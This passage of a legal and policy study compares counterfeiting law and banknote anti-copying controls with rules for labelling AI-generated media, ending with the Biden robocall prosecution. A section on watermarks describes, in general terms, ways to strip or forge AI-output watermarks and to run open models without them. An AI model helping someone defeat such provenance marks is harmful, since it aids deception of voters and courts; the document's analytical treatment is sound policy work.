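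*Salov v. Ukraine* (2005) closely resembles the election video example. During the 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov, a lawyer who represented one of the candidates, handed out copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma, who was standing for re-election, had died. A Ukrainian court convicted him of interfering with citizens' right to vote and gave him a five-year suspended sentence. The Strasbourg court held that the conviction violated article 10. Salov had not produced the newspaper, had distributed only a few copies and had doubted whether the report was true. The Ukrainian courts had not shown that he meant to deceive voters.

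The applicant in *Salov* was in much the same position as a campaign volunteer who suspects that an election video is fake but sends it on anyway. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a person may pass on information during an election even if he strongly suspects that it is untrue. An offence based on recklessness could therefore be open to challenge in Europe as well, at least when it covers political material and carries a heavy sentence. The person who first posted the video would find it much harder to rely on *Salov* if he knew it was fake and told others it was real.

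## Punishment and deterrence in the history of counterfeit money

Legislators who copy the offence of passing counterfeit money presumably want to deter people from passing fakes as well as punish those who do. In 1968 the American economist Gary Becker set out a simple model of how the threat of punishment might deter crime. In this model, a person multiplies the chance of punishment by what the punishment would cost him, and commits the crime only if he expects to gain more than that. Suppose a man could make £20 by spending a counterfeit note, with a one in 50 chance of a punishment he would pay £2,000 to avoid. His expected cost is £40, so under the model he would not spend the note.

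In this calculation, doubling the punishment has the same effect as doubling the chance of it, so severity would be the less expensive deterrent, because police are expensive and a legislature can lengthen a sentence with a few words. But people do not seem to respond equally to the two. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence, and that lengthening already long prison terms adds little. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar view in 2017, finding good evidence that more police reduce crime and much weaker evidence that harsher sentences do.

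Nagin distinguished between two kinds of "certainty". The evidence for deterrence is strongest for the chance of getting caught and weaker for the chance that someone already caught will go to prison.

Little of this research concerns counterfeiting. But the Bank of England's experience between 1797 and 1821, when people could be hanged for passing a forged £1 note, provides a test of whether severe punishment deters the crime.

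### The Bank of England's prosecutions

In February 1797, during the war with France, rumours of an invasion led people to withdraw so much gold that the government stopped the Bank of England from paying out any more. To keep money circulating, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. The introduction to the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007) describes the notes as poor in quality and easy to forge. Many of the people who used them had never handled paper money, and a labourer might earn less than £1 a week. Within weeks, forged notes were coming back to the Bank's cashiers in huge numbers.

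Forging a Bank of England note had been a capital offence since 1697, and knowingly passing a forged one ("uttering") since 1725. The Bank brought the prosecutions itself. Its solicitors, now Freshfields, directed a network of investigators, local lawyers and informers, and from 1802 a committee of directors decided whom to charge. In the busy years from 1811 to 1820, the Bank spent between £114 and £150 on each person it prosecuted, often over a note worth £1 or £2.

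Most of the convictions were for uttering, which meant knowingly passing a forged note. McGowen (2007) explains in *Managing the Gallows* that witnesses seldom saw anyone forge a note. Because uttering was a separate offence, the Bank did not have to find the printer. Critics complained that it was sending petty criminals to their deaths while the major forgers stayed free.

The historian Randall McGowen counted 2,131 prosecutions between 1797 and 1824. Barker and Green, in *Taking Money from Strangers*, quote a figure of 259,369 forged notes returned to the Bank over the same period. That is about one prosecution for every 122 returned notes, and the true rate was lower if some forgeries never came back.

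On Becker's model, even those odds should have been enough to deter people. A one in 122 chance of prosecution outweighs a gain of £1 for anybody who would pay more than £122 to avoid the punishment. That was more than five years' income at the average of about £23 a year, but most people would surely have given it up, if they had it, to avoid hanging or transportation to Australia. Yet forged notes kept appearing. The calculation is crude, because the risk varied from one passer to another and nobody knows how many people the threat of hanging deterred. Still, the result is what one would expect from Nagin's review when a severe punishment seldom follows the crime.

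### Fourteen years instead of the gallows

By 1801 the Bank's directors expected the small notes to circulate for years, and they worried about sending an "intolerable" number of people to the gallows. Their solicitors drafted a bill, which Parliament passed that May. The new law made it an offence to possess notes one knew to be forged, with a penalty of 14 years' transportation.

The Bank used the new offence mainly for plea bargaining. Charles Cottu, a French visitor quoted by McGowen, described the procedure. The prisoner faced two indictments, only one of them capital. In open court, the Bank's counsel asked whether he would plead guilty to the lesser charge. If he agreed, the Bank called no witnesses on the capital charge and the jury acquitted him of it.

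Mary England, whose letters are in the London Record Society volume, accepted such an offer in 1814. Constables had arrested her and her husband James for uttering. The Bank chose not to prosecute James, who abandoned the family and went to sea. Mary pleaded guilty to possession, then waited nine months in Newgate prison with their four children for a ship to New South Wales. When she wrote to tell the Bank she was destitute, it paid her 10s. 6d. a week until she left.

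In London the Bank made this offer to 88% of the women and 85% of the men it prosecuted, and 88% of those defendants accepted. About three in four of those prosecuted therefore avoided any risk of hanging. Refusing was risky even for defendants who were acquitted. Mary Singleton refused the offer, and a jury acquitted her of uttering in December 1820. The Bank then prosecuted her over a different note, and she pleaded guilty and received 14 years.

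The bargain made punishment somewhat less severe and conviction more certain. It did little to increase the chance of arrest, except when a prisoner offered information in the hope of better treatment. Even then, the solicitors were often unimpressed. They told a Bristol alderman in 1804 that "knowing who fabricates notes without being able to take them is not much help".

Between 1804 and 1834, trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, for forging or passing Bank of England notes led to 565 sentences of transportation and 126 of death, 58 of which were carried out. This was harsh for a property crime. Over roughly the same period, while shoplifting and pickpocketing were still capital crimes, London judges sentenced 64 shoplifters and eight pickpockets to death, but none was hanged. The Bank kept thorough statistics on its prosecutions but did not count the executions. McGowen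 takes this as a sign that the Bank did not want to be seen as deciding who died.

### Juries and the end of the death penalty

A severe penalty can make punishment less certain if juries will not impose it. Thomas Fowell Buxton, a member of Parliament, warned in 1821 that the nation "rebelled against such continual slaughter" and would not help to carry it out. In 1820, one of the Bank's agents told its solicitors to object to a juror who, according to his fellow jurors, would not convict "in any Bank case". Another politician, Henry Brougham, said in 1830 that the Bank prosecuted only when it was confident of winning and would drop a case at the least sign of defeat.

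The solicitors thought the problem was exaggerated. They later wrote that verdicts depended more on how the judge directed the jury than on the jurors' feelings. They had an interest in saying so because they wanted to keep the death penalty. But they had also watched more of these trials than anyone else, and a few notorious acquittals could easily have misled the public.

In 1821 a legal adviser to the Bank argued that the "severity and certainty of punishment" had deterred many would-be forgers. By certainty he meant that execution almost always followed conviction. The Old Bailey figures do not support him, since most of those convicted never received a death sentence and fewer than half of those condemned to death were hanged. However, the figures run to 1834, and executions may have been more frequent in the years he had in mind. Even so, he was describing what happened after conviction,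 whereas Nagin's finding concerns the chance of being caught.

Parliament ended the death penalty for forging and passing Bank notes in 1832. The forgery crisis was long over by then. Gold payments had resumed in 1821, and the Bank had stopped issuing small notes. It also stopped prosecuting people for possessing forged notes that year. It revived the charge only when it briefly issued small notes again, in four cases in 1826 and one in 1829. The Bank chose whom to charge, so its prosecutions are a poor measure of how much forgery there was. But the timing suggests that withdrawing an easily copied note, which a poor customer could spend without attracting attention, did more to end the crisis than two decades of hangings.

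### Shopkeepers and strangers

People who took notes in payment had their own reasons to stop forgeries. London shopkeepers had little hope of compensation if they accepted a forged note, but they would lose customers if they refused notes. Barker and Green examined 204 alleged passings in Old Bailey trials from these years to see how shopkeepers dealt with this problem.

Some shopkeepers examined the watermark, the signature or the feel of the paper. They also judged the customer, and placed great trust in anyone who seemed local. In 68% of the cases, the stranger had claimed to live nearby, and shopkeepers commonly wrote the customer's name and address on the back of the note. In 1818, Harriet Skelton exploited this trust by giving each shop a different false address between 200 and 800 metres away, close enough to make her a neighbour but too far for the shopkeeper to expect to recognise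 her.

In 31% of the cases, the shopkeeper asked a relative, an employee or a neighbour for a second opinion. Only 2% consulted a bank before accepting the note. Seeking a second opinion could itself be legally risky. In 1798 a shoemaker, William Algar, doubted a note and sent it to two neighbours in turn for change, but both refused it. He told the court that he then sent it to a third man "only to inspect into it". Asking for change again would have meant offering a note that Algar now had good reason to think was forged.

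Shopkeepers sometimes caught the people who passed them forged notes. In 1817, William King, a Chelsea grocer, sold a quarter of a pound of tea to Stephen Clifton and accepted a forged £1 note because it had a watermark. King then went out to the street and found Clifton with two other men, one of whom had just bought the same quantity of tea next door with another £1 note. King held Clifton until a constable came, and Clifton was sentenced to 14 years' transportation. The certainty of punishment depended partly on recipients like King, who had a loss to recover.

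These cases cannot show how often checking worked, because there was seldom a trial when a shopkeeper refused a note. Shopkeepers who testified also had good reason to exaggerate how carefully they had checked.

### A model of counterfeiters and recipients

Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, built a mathematical model of two linked games in which counterfeiters decide how good to make their notes and recipients decide how carefully to check them.

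The first, which they call "cat and mouse", sets counterfeiters against recipients and the police. A counterfeiter prints *x* notes with a face value of *D* each. Better quality costs more, but makes the notes harder to detect. If *F* is the fraction of his notes that get into circulation, *C* is his production cost and *L* is the punishment he can expect, then:

profit = (*F* × *x* × *D*) − *C* − *L*

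Anyone can take up counterfeiting, so profit cannot stay above zero for long. If it did, more people would start printing, recipients would check more carefully, and *F* would fall until the profit disappeared. Recipients therefore end up checking just carefully enough to keep counterfeiters' profit at zero.

In the second game, "hot potato", honest people pass fakes to one another without knowing it. A recipient loses the value of a note only if three things happen: somebody hands him a fake, he misses it, and the next person catches it. Let *k* be the share of notes that are fake, *m* the chance that he misses one and *d* the chance of discovery when he spends it. He chooses his effort to make this total as small as possible:

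cost of effort + (*k* × *m* × *D* × *d*)

When other people check more carefully, *d* rises, so he should check more carefully too, or he will be left with the bad note. If there were no counterfeits, *k* would be zero, nobody would check, and counterfeiting would be profitable again. In the model's equilibrium, therefore, a few fakes remain in circulation, enough to keep people checking.

Harsher punishment makes counterfeiting less profitable, which reduces the number of fakes but also gives people less reason to check for them. With the parameters from the paper's worked example, its equations imply that for a $20 note, doubling the expected punishment cuts the share of fakes from about 12% to 6%, and the chance that a recipient spots a fake from 70% to 47%. These rates are far higher than real ones, so only the direction of the changes matters. *Counterfeit $$$*, an early version of the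 theory by Quercioli and Smith, warned that law enforcement could crowd out checking and so have "perverse consequences". In the published model, heavier punishment always reduces the share of fakes despite this effect.

### How the model fits American data

All counterfeit US money that police or the public find in the country must go to the Secret Service, so the records are unusually good. They list "seized" notes, which police confiscate before they circulate, separately from "passed" notes, which somebody has already accepted. Quercioli and Smith had data on about 5.6 million seized notes and 8.5 million passed notes from 1995 to 2004. The table gives the average number of passed counterfeits found each year per million notes in circulation, from 1990 to 2007.

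| Note | Passed counterfeits per million |
|---|---|
| $1 | 2 |
| $5 | 19 |
| $10 | 71 |
| $20 | 72 |
| $50 | 50 |
| $100 | 81 |

The model predicts very few fakes of the lowest notes, because the proceeds barely cover the cost and the risk, and few fakes of very valuable notes, because people examine them closely. The American figures match only the first prediction, since the $100 note has the highest counterfeiting rate. The euro, which has higher denominations, fits better. The counterfeiting rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200 note.

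The model also explains why police seizures do not rise in proportion to the value of the note. If every fake were equally good, a fake $100 note would need to get into circulation only a twentieth as often as a fake $5 note to earn the counterfeiter the same profit. In fact, the number of notes printed for each one that circulates less than doubles between $5 and $100, because counterfeiters spend more on the quality of their $100 notes and so get more of them past people who check.

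The best evidence that people check notes more carefully when more money is at stake comes from the Federal Reserve Banks, which receive worn and surplus notes from commercial banks. From $1 up to $50, the lower the denomination, the larger the share of its counterfeits that reached the Federal Reserve before anyone caught them. Fakes of low notes are usually the crudest, but hardly anybody looks closely at a $1 note. The pattern does not hold at $100, perhaps because the best fakes get past bank staff as well.

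The claim that heavier sentences reduce both counterfeiting and checking follows from the model's equations, but none of these findings tests it. The findings compare different notes and periods, while the model assumes the same expected penalty for every note.

Quercioli and Smith also leave uttering by ordinary people out of their model by assuming that nobody knowingly passes on a fake. A shopkeeper who learns that a note is bad therefore always bears the loss, and she checks notes because she fears that loss. If she could safely offer a refused note to one wholesaler after another until somebody took it, she would have less reason to examine it when she first received it. The law against uttering may therefore encourage checking, even though heavier punishment for counterfeiters discourages it. This is an inference from the model, not one of its results, but it suggests that the offence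 has a use beyond deterring professional criminals.

### How much of the credit belongs to the law

Counterfeit notes are now rare. Quercioli and Smith estimate that about one in 10,000 US notes is fake, and report that counterfeits cost the American public $80 million in 2011, more than twice as much as in 2003. The European Central Bank counted about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in 2024. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the euro rate is based on fakes found during a year and the US rate is an estimate of the share of notes that are fake.

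Heavy sentences cannot explain much of the variation in these rates. The federal maximum is the same for a fake $1 note as for a fake $100 note, but passed counterfeits of the $100 note are about 40 times as common. Conviction also did not become less likely as losses grew. The Secret Service estimates that close to 99% of counterfeiting arrests end in conviction, though this figure does not measure how many counterfeiters it arrests.

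Police once stopped most counterfeit money before it reached anybody. They seized about 90% of it from 1970 to 1985, but only about 20% from 2000 to 2007, after cheap digital printing had spread production among many small producers. The public and the banks now find most of the rest. Even so, the rate of passed counterfeits rose by only about 75% from 1970, which suggests that checking made up for much of what the police no longer caught. Checking can be very effective when a fake is easy to see. In Canada in the 1970s, new coloured notes, which were also harder to copy, cut passed counterfeits by 93% to 99% from their peaks.

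Checking a note takes recipients very little effort. Quercioli and Smith estimate that the cost of looking slightly harder at a note is highest for the $100 note, at about a quarter of a cent.

These figures can't be divided into shares of credit for the law and for checking, because each depends on the other. A recipient who spots a fake may give the police their first lead, and a counterfeiter who fears the police prints fewer notes for recipients to miss. The law was also always in force, so nobody has seen how well checking would work without it. But the largest changes in counterfeiting, in London after 1821, in Canada in the 1970s and in America in the 1990s, all followed changes in the notes or in the cost of copying them. The criminal law probably kept counterfeiting small and secretive, and made people bear the loss of a bad note instead of passing it on. There is little reason to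 think that either effect required the death penalty in the past, or requires a 20-year maximum sentence now.

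## Cheap copying and controls on the machines that copy

Someone forging Bank of England notes in 1800 needed an engraved copper plate, a press and the skill to use both. Later forgers could photograph a note and transfer the image to a plate for an offset press, which took less artistry but still required training and costly equipment. Counterfeiters used lithography, which includes offset printing, for 90% of fake US notes, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). They had to print large batches to recover their costs, and the Secret Service could usually trace batches of that size to their source and seize the notes.

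Colour copiers, scanners and inkjet printers made such batches unnecessary. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, a good enough inkjet printer cost as little as $300, and inkjet printers accounted for 0.5% of counterfeit currency in fiscal 1995. All digital methods together produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States that year. The digital share reached nearly 40% by 2002, according to the US government's *Deterrence Fact Sheet*, and 54% by 2005, according to the National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006). Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) gives a later Secret Service figure of nearly 60%, though this is a share of the value recovered.

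A counterfeiter with a printer can make a few notes whenever he needs them, so he has no stock for the police to find. That helps explain why American police came to seize so little counterfeit money before anyone spent it. The National Academies reported that abroad, seized notes still outnumbered passed ones by four to one. Digital counterfeits were also less common worldwide than in the United States, at nearly 35%.

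The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) predicted that within five to ten years better software would give a casual counterfeiter the abilities of a computer graphics specialist. It also warned that counterfeiters were using the internet to share methods and find materials. Software has since helped makers of fake recordings even more, because a video generator can produce footage of an event from a written description, while a counterfeiter still has to copy an existing note.

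### What central banks and manufacturers did

Central banks first made notes harder to copy. A scanner records how a note looks from one angle, so it cannot capture ink that changes colour when the note tilts, a watermark that appears only against the light, or a thread inside the paper. These features help only if somebody checks them. Nextgov describes a woman who soaked $5 notes in degreaser, scrubbed off the ink with a toothbrush, dried them with a hairdryer and reprinted them as $50 and $100 notes. The paper was genuine and felt it, so a cashier had to notice that any thread or watermark belonged to a $5 note.

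Next, manufacturers built copiers that block attempts to copy money. Since about 1996 many banknotes have carried a pattern of five small rings that these copiers can detect. The rings on some American notes are the zeros in small yellow numerals. Central banks never announced the pattern. Markus Kuhn, a computer security researcher, found it in 2002 when a Xerox copier would not reproduce a €10 note, and named it the EURion constellation because it reminded him of Orion.

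Home computers needed a different control. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on what became the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The Bank for International Settlements announced it in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). A digital watermark in the note's artwork lets software recognise a scanned note and refuse to process it. Companies adopted the system voluntarily and quietly. GCN (2004) reported that the banks had asked Adobe not to publicise that its software contained the code. According to Currency News, the group of central banks behind the system had 35 members by the time they extended their contract for the watermark to the end of 2029.

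It is hard to say how much the system achieved. The digital share of American counterfeits kept rising after 2004, but that share does not show how many people tried to copy a note and gave up. The system probably stops an office worker who tries to scan a $20 note out of curiosity, but it is less likely to stop someone willing to look for software without the block, such as the free image editor GIMP.

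Many colour laser printers and copiers also print a grid of tiny yellow dots on each page, which encodes the device's serial number and often the date and time. Xerox developed the dots in the 1980s to calm fears that its copiers would be used for counterfeiting, but the public learned of them only in 2004, when Dutch investigators used them to pursue counterfeiters. The dots do not prevent copying, but they can lead police to the machine. They also appear on political leaflets and leaked documents, whose writers may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The Counterfeit Deterrence System does not have this drawback. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the system does not track anyone's use of a computer.

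Finally, legislators banned the means of copying. Section 474 of Title 18 of the US Code, which once dealt mainly with printing plates, now also covers anyone who scans, transmits or keeps a digital image of US currency with intent to defraud. Section 17 of the UK's 1981 Act makes it an offence to possess, without lawful authority or excuse, anything one knows to be specially designed or adapted for counterfeiting notes. EU law requires member states to punish fraudulent possession of counterfeiting software and of security features such as holograms.

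| Control on money | Closest counterpart for recordings | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark, thread and colour-changing ink | A digital signature added by the camera | Most genuine recordings have none |
| Copiers and software that refuse banknotes | Generators that refuse to imitate real people | A face carries no hidden pattern, and users can run other generators |
| Yellow dots from printers | A watermark or identifier in AI output | Users of private models can leave it out |
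| Bans on plates and digital images | Bans on certain AI tools | Most generators also have lawful uses |
| Bans on misusing security features | Bans on removing or forging labels | Files often lose labels by accident |

Refusal is the hardest of these controls to apply to video generators. A copier only has to recognise a few hundred known banknote designs, each with a pattern that central banks added for this purpose. A video generator would have to judge whether a request for a video of a county official at a lectern is for a training film or a hoax. A company can block requests for specific politicians, but the official in the election video is probably not famous enough to be on its list.

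### Marks, signatures and detectors

Provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it was edited. Software usually secures this record with a digital signature, by computing a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed it, and can detect later changes because altering even one pixel changes the hash. These checks work only while the signature is attached to the file, and a screenshot does not include it.

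A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. The generator alters many pixels or audio samples by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the key tests whether the pattern appears more strongly than chance would explain. A good watermark survives compression and some cropping, but it carries much less information than a signed record, and people usually need the provider's tool to read it.

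The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's guide for AI companies, concluded that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough. For images, audio and video, it therefore generally requires at least two layers: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. An earlier draft required that the public be able to read the watermark, but the final version softened this requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields.

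Using both metadata and a watermark still does not stop a determined person. In a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks from a set of images with very little loss of quality. A common method is to add noise to the picture and have another AI model remove it, which redraws the details that contained the watermark. Filming the screen with a phone discards the metadata and may weaken the watermark.

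Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could also forge certain watermarks on real photographs without the secret key. An official who had announced the wrong voting date could use this method to make a genuine video of the announcement test as AI-generated.

People who run a model on their own computers may be able to prevent it from adding a watermark at all. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, was released in 2022 with code that added the watermark in a separate step, which users could delete. Developers can instead train a model so that the watermark is harder to separate from its output, but someone who has the model can retrain it to remove the watermark.

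Detectors, which do not need the maker's cooperation, are programs trained on real and fake examples to find traces of generation, such as unnatural texture or breathing. They tend to do worse on fakes unlike those in their training. Chandra and colleagues tested this in 2025 with material that people had shared on social media and elsewhere during 2024. Freely available detectors' accuracy scores were 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both detectors and generators have changed since then, so these results are better evidence of the general problem than of how well any product on sale in late 2026 works.

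When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the videos it flags. Suppose one video in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. Out of 10,000 videos, it will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so about 85% of the flagged videos will be genuine. An investigator therefore needs other evidence, such as the identity of the account that first posted the video or testimony from people who attended the event.

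Marks also don't help viewers who never see them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video, with provenance data attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

### What the law requires of toolmakers and platforms

The EU, China and California now require AI companies to mark their output. All three rely mainly on regulators and civil or administrative penalties, and their rules apply whether or not anyone uses the output to deceive.

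Under article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers must make sure that software can recognise their systems' images, audio, video and text as artificial. Article 50(4) requires professional users to disclose deepfakes. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that legislators postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems in July but left the transparency duties almost untouched. Only providers of generators already on the market were given more time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

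Companies can sign the voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The maximum fine for breaking article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The duties are too new for anyone to say how well they work.

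The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also created the closest equivalent to a ban on printing plates. It prohibits companies from marketing AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because the company failed to take reasonable precautions. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

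This rule falls between Daniel Dennett's proposal to hold AI companies strictly liable for misuse and the exemptions for toolmakers in some American deepfake statutes. A careful company is not liable even if somebody defeats its safeguards, but it must respond to misuse it learns about. The rule would be hard to extend to deceptive recordings in general, because a film studio and a hoaxer may want the same synthetic footage of a flood. Hardly anybody, by contrast, has a lawful reason to make intimate images of people without their consent.

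The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put visible or audible labels on content that could confuse the public, as well as hidden labels in the metadata. A user may ask for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's labelling duties and then keep records for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it.

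Chinese platforms must check uploads and attach one of three notices. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user has declared the content to be AI-generated, the platform says that it may be. If the platform has found only traces of generation, it says that it suspects the content is AI-generated. These three notices reflect the strength of the evidence better than a verdict of real or fake.

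California's AI Transparency Act began to apply in August 2026, but legislators rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act previously covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any that the public can use in California. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one, as far as is technically feasible, and provide a free tool for reading it.

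SB 1000 requires the hidden label to give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier (bill text published by CalMatters, 2026). A printer's yellow dots record similar information. But the tool must not reveal personal information unless the person concerned agrees, so a prosecutor would presumably have to ask the company which customer made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

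SB 1000 exempts "minor modification" from labelling and lists sharpening as an example. If software adds a false digit while sharpening a driver's photograph of a number plate, the picture could contain false evidence without a label to warn the police.

From 1 January 2027, under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), websites that offer generators for download must not knowingly supply any that fail to add the required label. Social platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data and show users what it contains. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in a hidden label for genuine recordings and switch it on by default. An analysis by the California Legislature describes the plan as making generators disclose that content is "fake" and recording devices disclose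 that it is "real".

### Tampering with a label

Removing the label from a fake is like disguising a flaw in a counterfeit note, because both hide a sign that would have warned the recipient. China's measures forbid any organisation or person to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a required label, or to supply others with tools for doing so. The ban on forgery could also apply to someone who adds an AI label to a genuine recording to discredit it, a tactic that most laws against passing off deepfakes do not address. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

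California's ban is narrower. Large platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data from uploads, so far as this is technically feasible. A second law of 30 September (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026) extends the ban to files that users download. If a platform lets people download provenance data separately, the law also requires a format that makes the data hard to attach to unrelated content. These rules don't apply to a private person who crops an "AI-generated" label off a comedian's video and sends the video to a newspaper.

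In Europe, companies that sign the code promise to do their best to make their marks impossible to remove, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Article 50 itself does not make it an offence for a private user to remove a mark.

An offence of removing AI labels could make passing off easier to prove. Deliberately cutting the label out of a video shows that the person knew the video was synthetic, much as engraving a counterfeit plate shows that a forger knew the notes were fake. The prosecutor would still have to show who removed the label, since platforms strip metadata automatically and a person may receive a copy that has already lost its label.

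The offence would also have to require intent, because people delete metadata to save space or to hide where they live, and a journalist may do it to protect a source. Legislators could use American copyright law as a model. Section 1202 of Title 17 bans the intentional removal of copyright information from a work by someone who knows that this will help infringement. In civil claims, reasonable grounds to know are enough. A law on AI labels could likewise punish people who remove a label to make others believe the recording is genuine, and leave careless removal to civil claims.

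### Many generators and no issuer

The controls on copying money depended on a few organisations cooperating. A few dozen central banks designed the notes, and they had to persuade only the main manufacturers of copiers, printers and imaging software. The manufacturers lost little by agreeing, since hardly any honest customers want to print banknotes. Central banks could also keep details of the controls secret, which would be difficult with a standard that thousands of AI companies had to follow.

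Many developers publish open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run privately. Once a model is released, its developer cannot recall the copies. California regulates download sites because most users get their models from a few large ones. But the rule applies only when a site knows that a model does not add labels, and it does not affect models that people have already saved or can get from a site abroad. If labeling becomes normal among commercial services, people who want to deceive will have more reason to use models that add no labels.

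Marking can still help, because many people who pass off fakes are not especially skilled or determined and will use whatever app is on their phone. A label may also keep honest viewers from passing the fake on. But widespread marking could make unmarked fakes more convincing if people come to assume that anything without a label is real.

A recording also has no issuer to authenticate it, and a detector can only estimate how likely it is that a camera produced a file.

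One reply is that cameras could do some of an issuer's work. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip, and the camera signs each photograph or video as it records it. Editing software can then add signed entries for later changes, so a viewer can see that a newspaper cropped the picture but did not add anybody to it. The burden of marking shifts to honest people, who have a reason to keep the signature, from fakers, who have every reason to remove an AI label. The number of open-weight generators also doesn't matter, because none of them has a camera's key.

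The signature proves only that a certain device recorded something at a certain time. If someone points a signing camera at a fake displayed on a high-quality screen, the camera will sign the picture, much as the woman with the degreaser printed a false $100 note on genuine paper. Depth sensors can make this harder. Manufacturers can also make mistakes. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image that it had not properly authenticated.

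Old cameras are a more lasting problem. The United States has never cancelled its old banknotes, so a counterfeiter can copy an early design that lacks modern security features. The Bank of England avoids this by withdrawing old notes, but nobody can withdraw the phones people already own. For many years most genuine recordings will have no signature, and viewers would be wrong to treat them as fake. If they did, the people most likely to lose credibility would be those with cheap phones, or witnesses who turned signing off because they were afraid of the police.

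Signatures are more useful when viewers already expect one from a particular source. A county election office could sign all its announcements now and tell voters and journalists how to check them. Anyone who checked a fake of the county's webcast would then find that it had no valid signature. The man with the election video could get around this by choosing a fake that looked like a bystander's phone footage, which nobody would expect the county to have signed.

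## How often deceptive synthetic media is prosecuted

There is no reliable figure for the share of deceptive recordings that lead to a prosecution, because nobody collects and counts the recordings. The Bank of England could estimate how few of the people passing forged notes it caught, because the notes came back to its cashiers, who counted them. The cases over deceptive recordings that have reached court do show what prosecutors charge people with and where they have difficulty. Two of them went before juries in the same New Hampshire county, 15 months apart, and both juries acquitted.

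### The Biden robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls and had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* adds that he disguised the caller's number so the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat.

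Several county attorneys charged Kramer, and the charges were tried together. He faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year in jail. New Hampshire's deepfake offence did not take effect until January 2025, so prosecutors could not use it.

Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He said that campaign workers who used it kept calling him, and that he was worried nobody was regulating it. He had made a New Year's resolution to act, and thought of the robocall as "my one good deed this year".

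His defence also argued that neither law applied. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had stripped New Hampshire of its traditional early place in the primary calendar. The defence said this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, which the voter suppression law did not cover. The committee had threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the party convention but later dropped the threat, which makes the vote look less meaningless. On the other charges, the defence said that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden had kept his name off the ballot, though he won on write-in votes.

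In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer writes that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence's legal arguments, but this is an inference from the verdict.

Those arguments would not have helped Kramer against a charge modelled on the British banknote offence. The prosecutor would have had to prove that the voice was fake, that Kramer knew it was and that he presented it as real. Neither the status of the primary nor his wish to warn the public would have mattered. A charge under New Hampshire's new offence would have been much less certain to succeed, because that offence requires a purpose of harming the person imitated, and Kramer's message was directed at voters.

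The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, nine months before the criminal verdict, but he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Unlike a political consultant, a telephone company has to keep dealing with the commission, which gives it a reason to settle.

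### The police officer's voice

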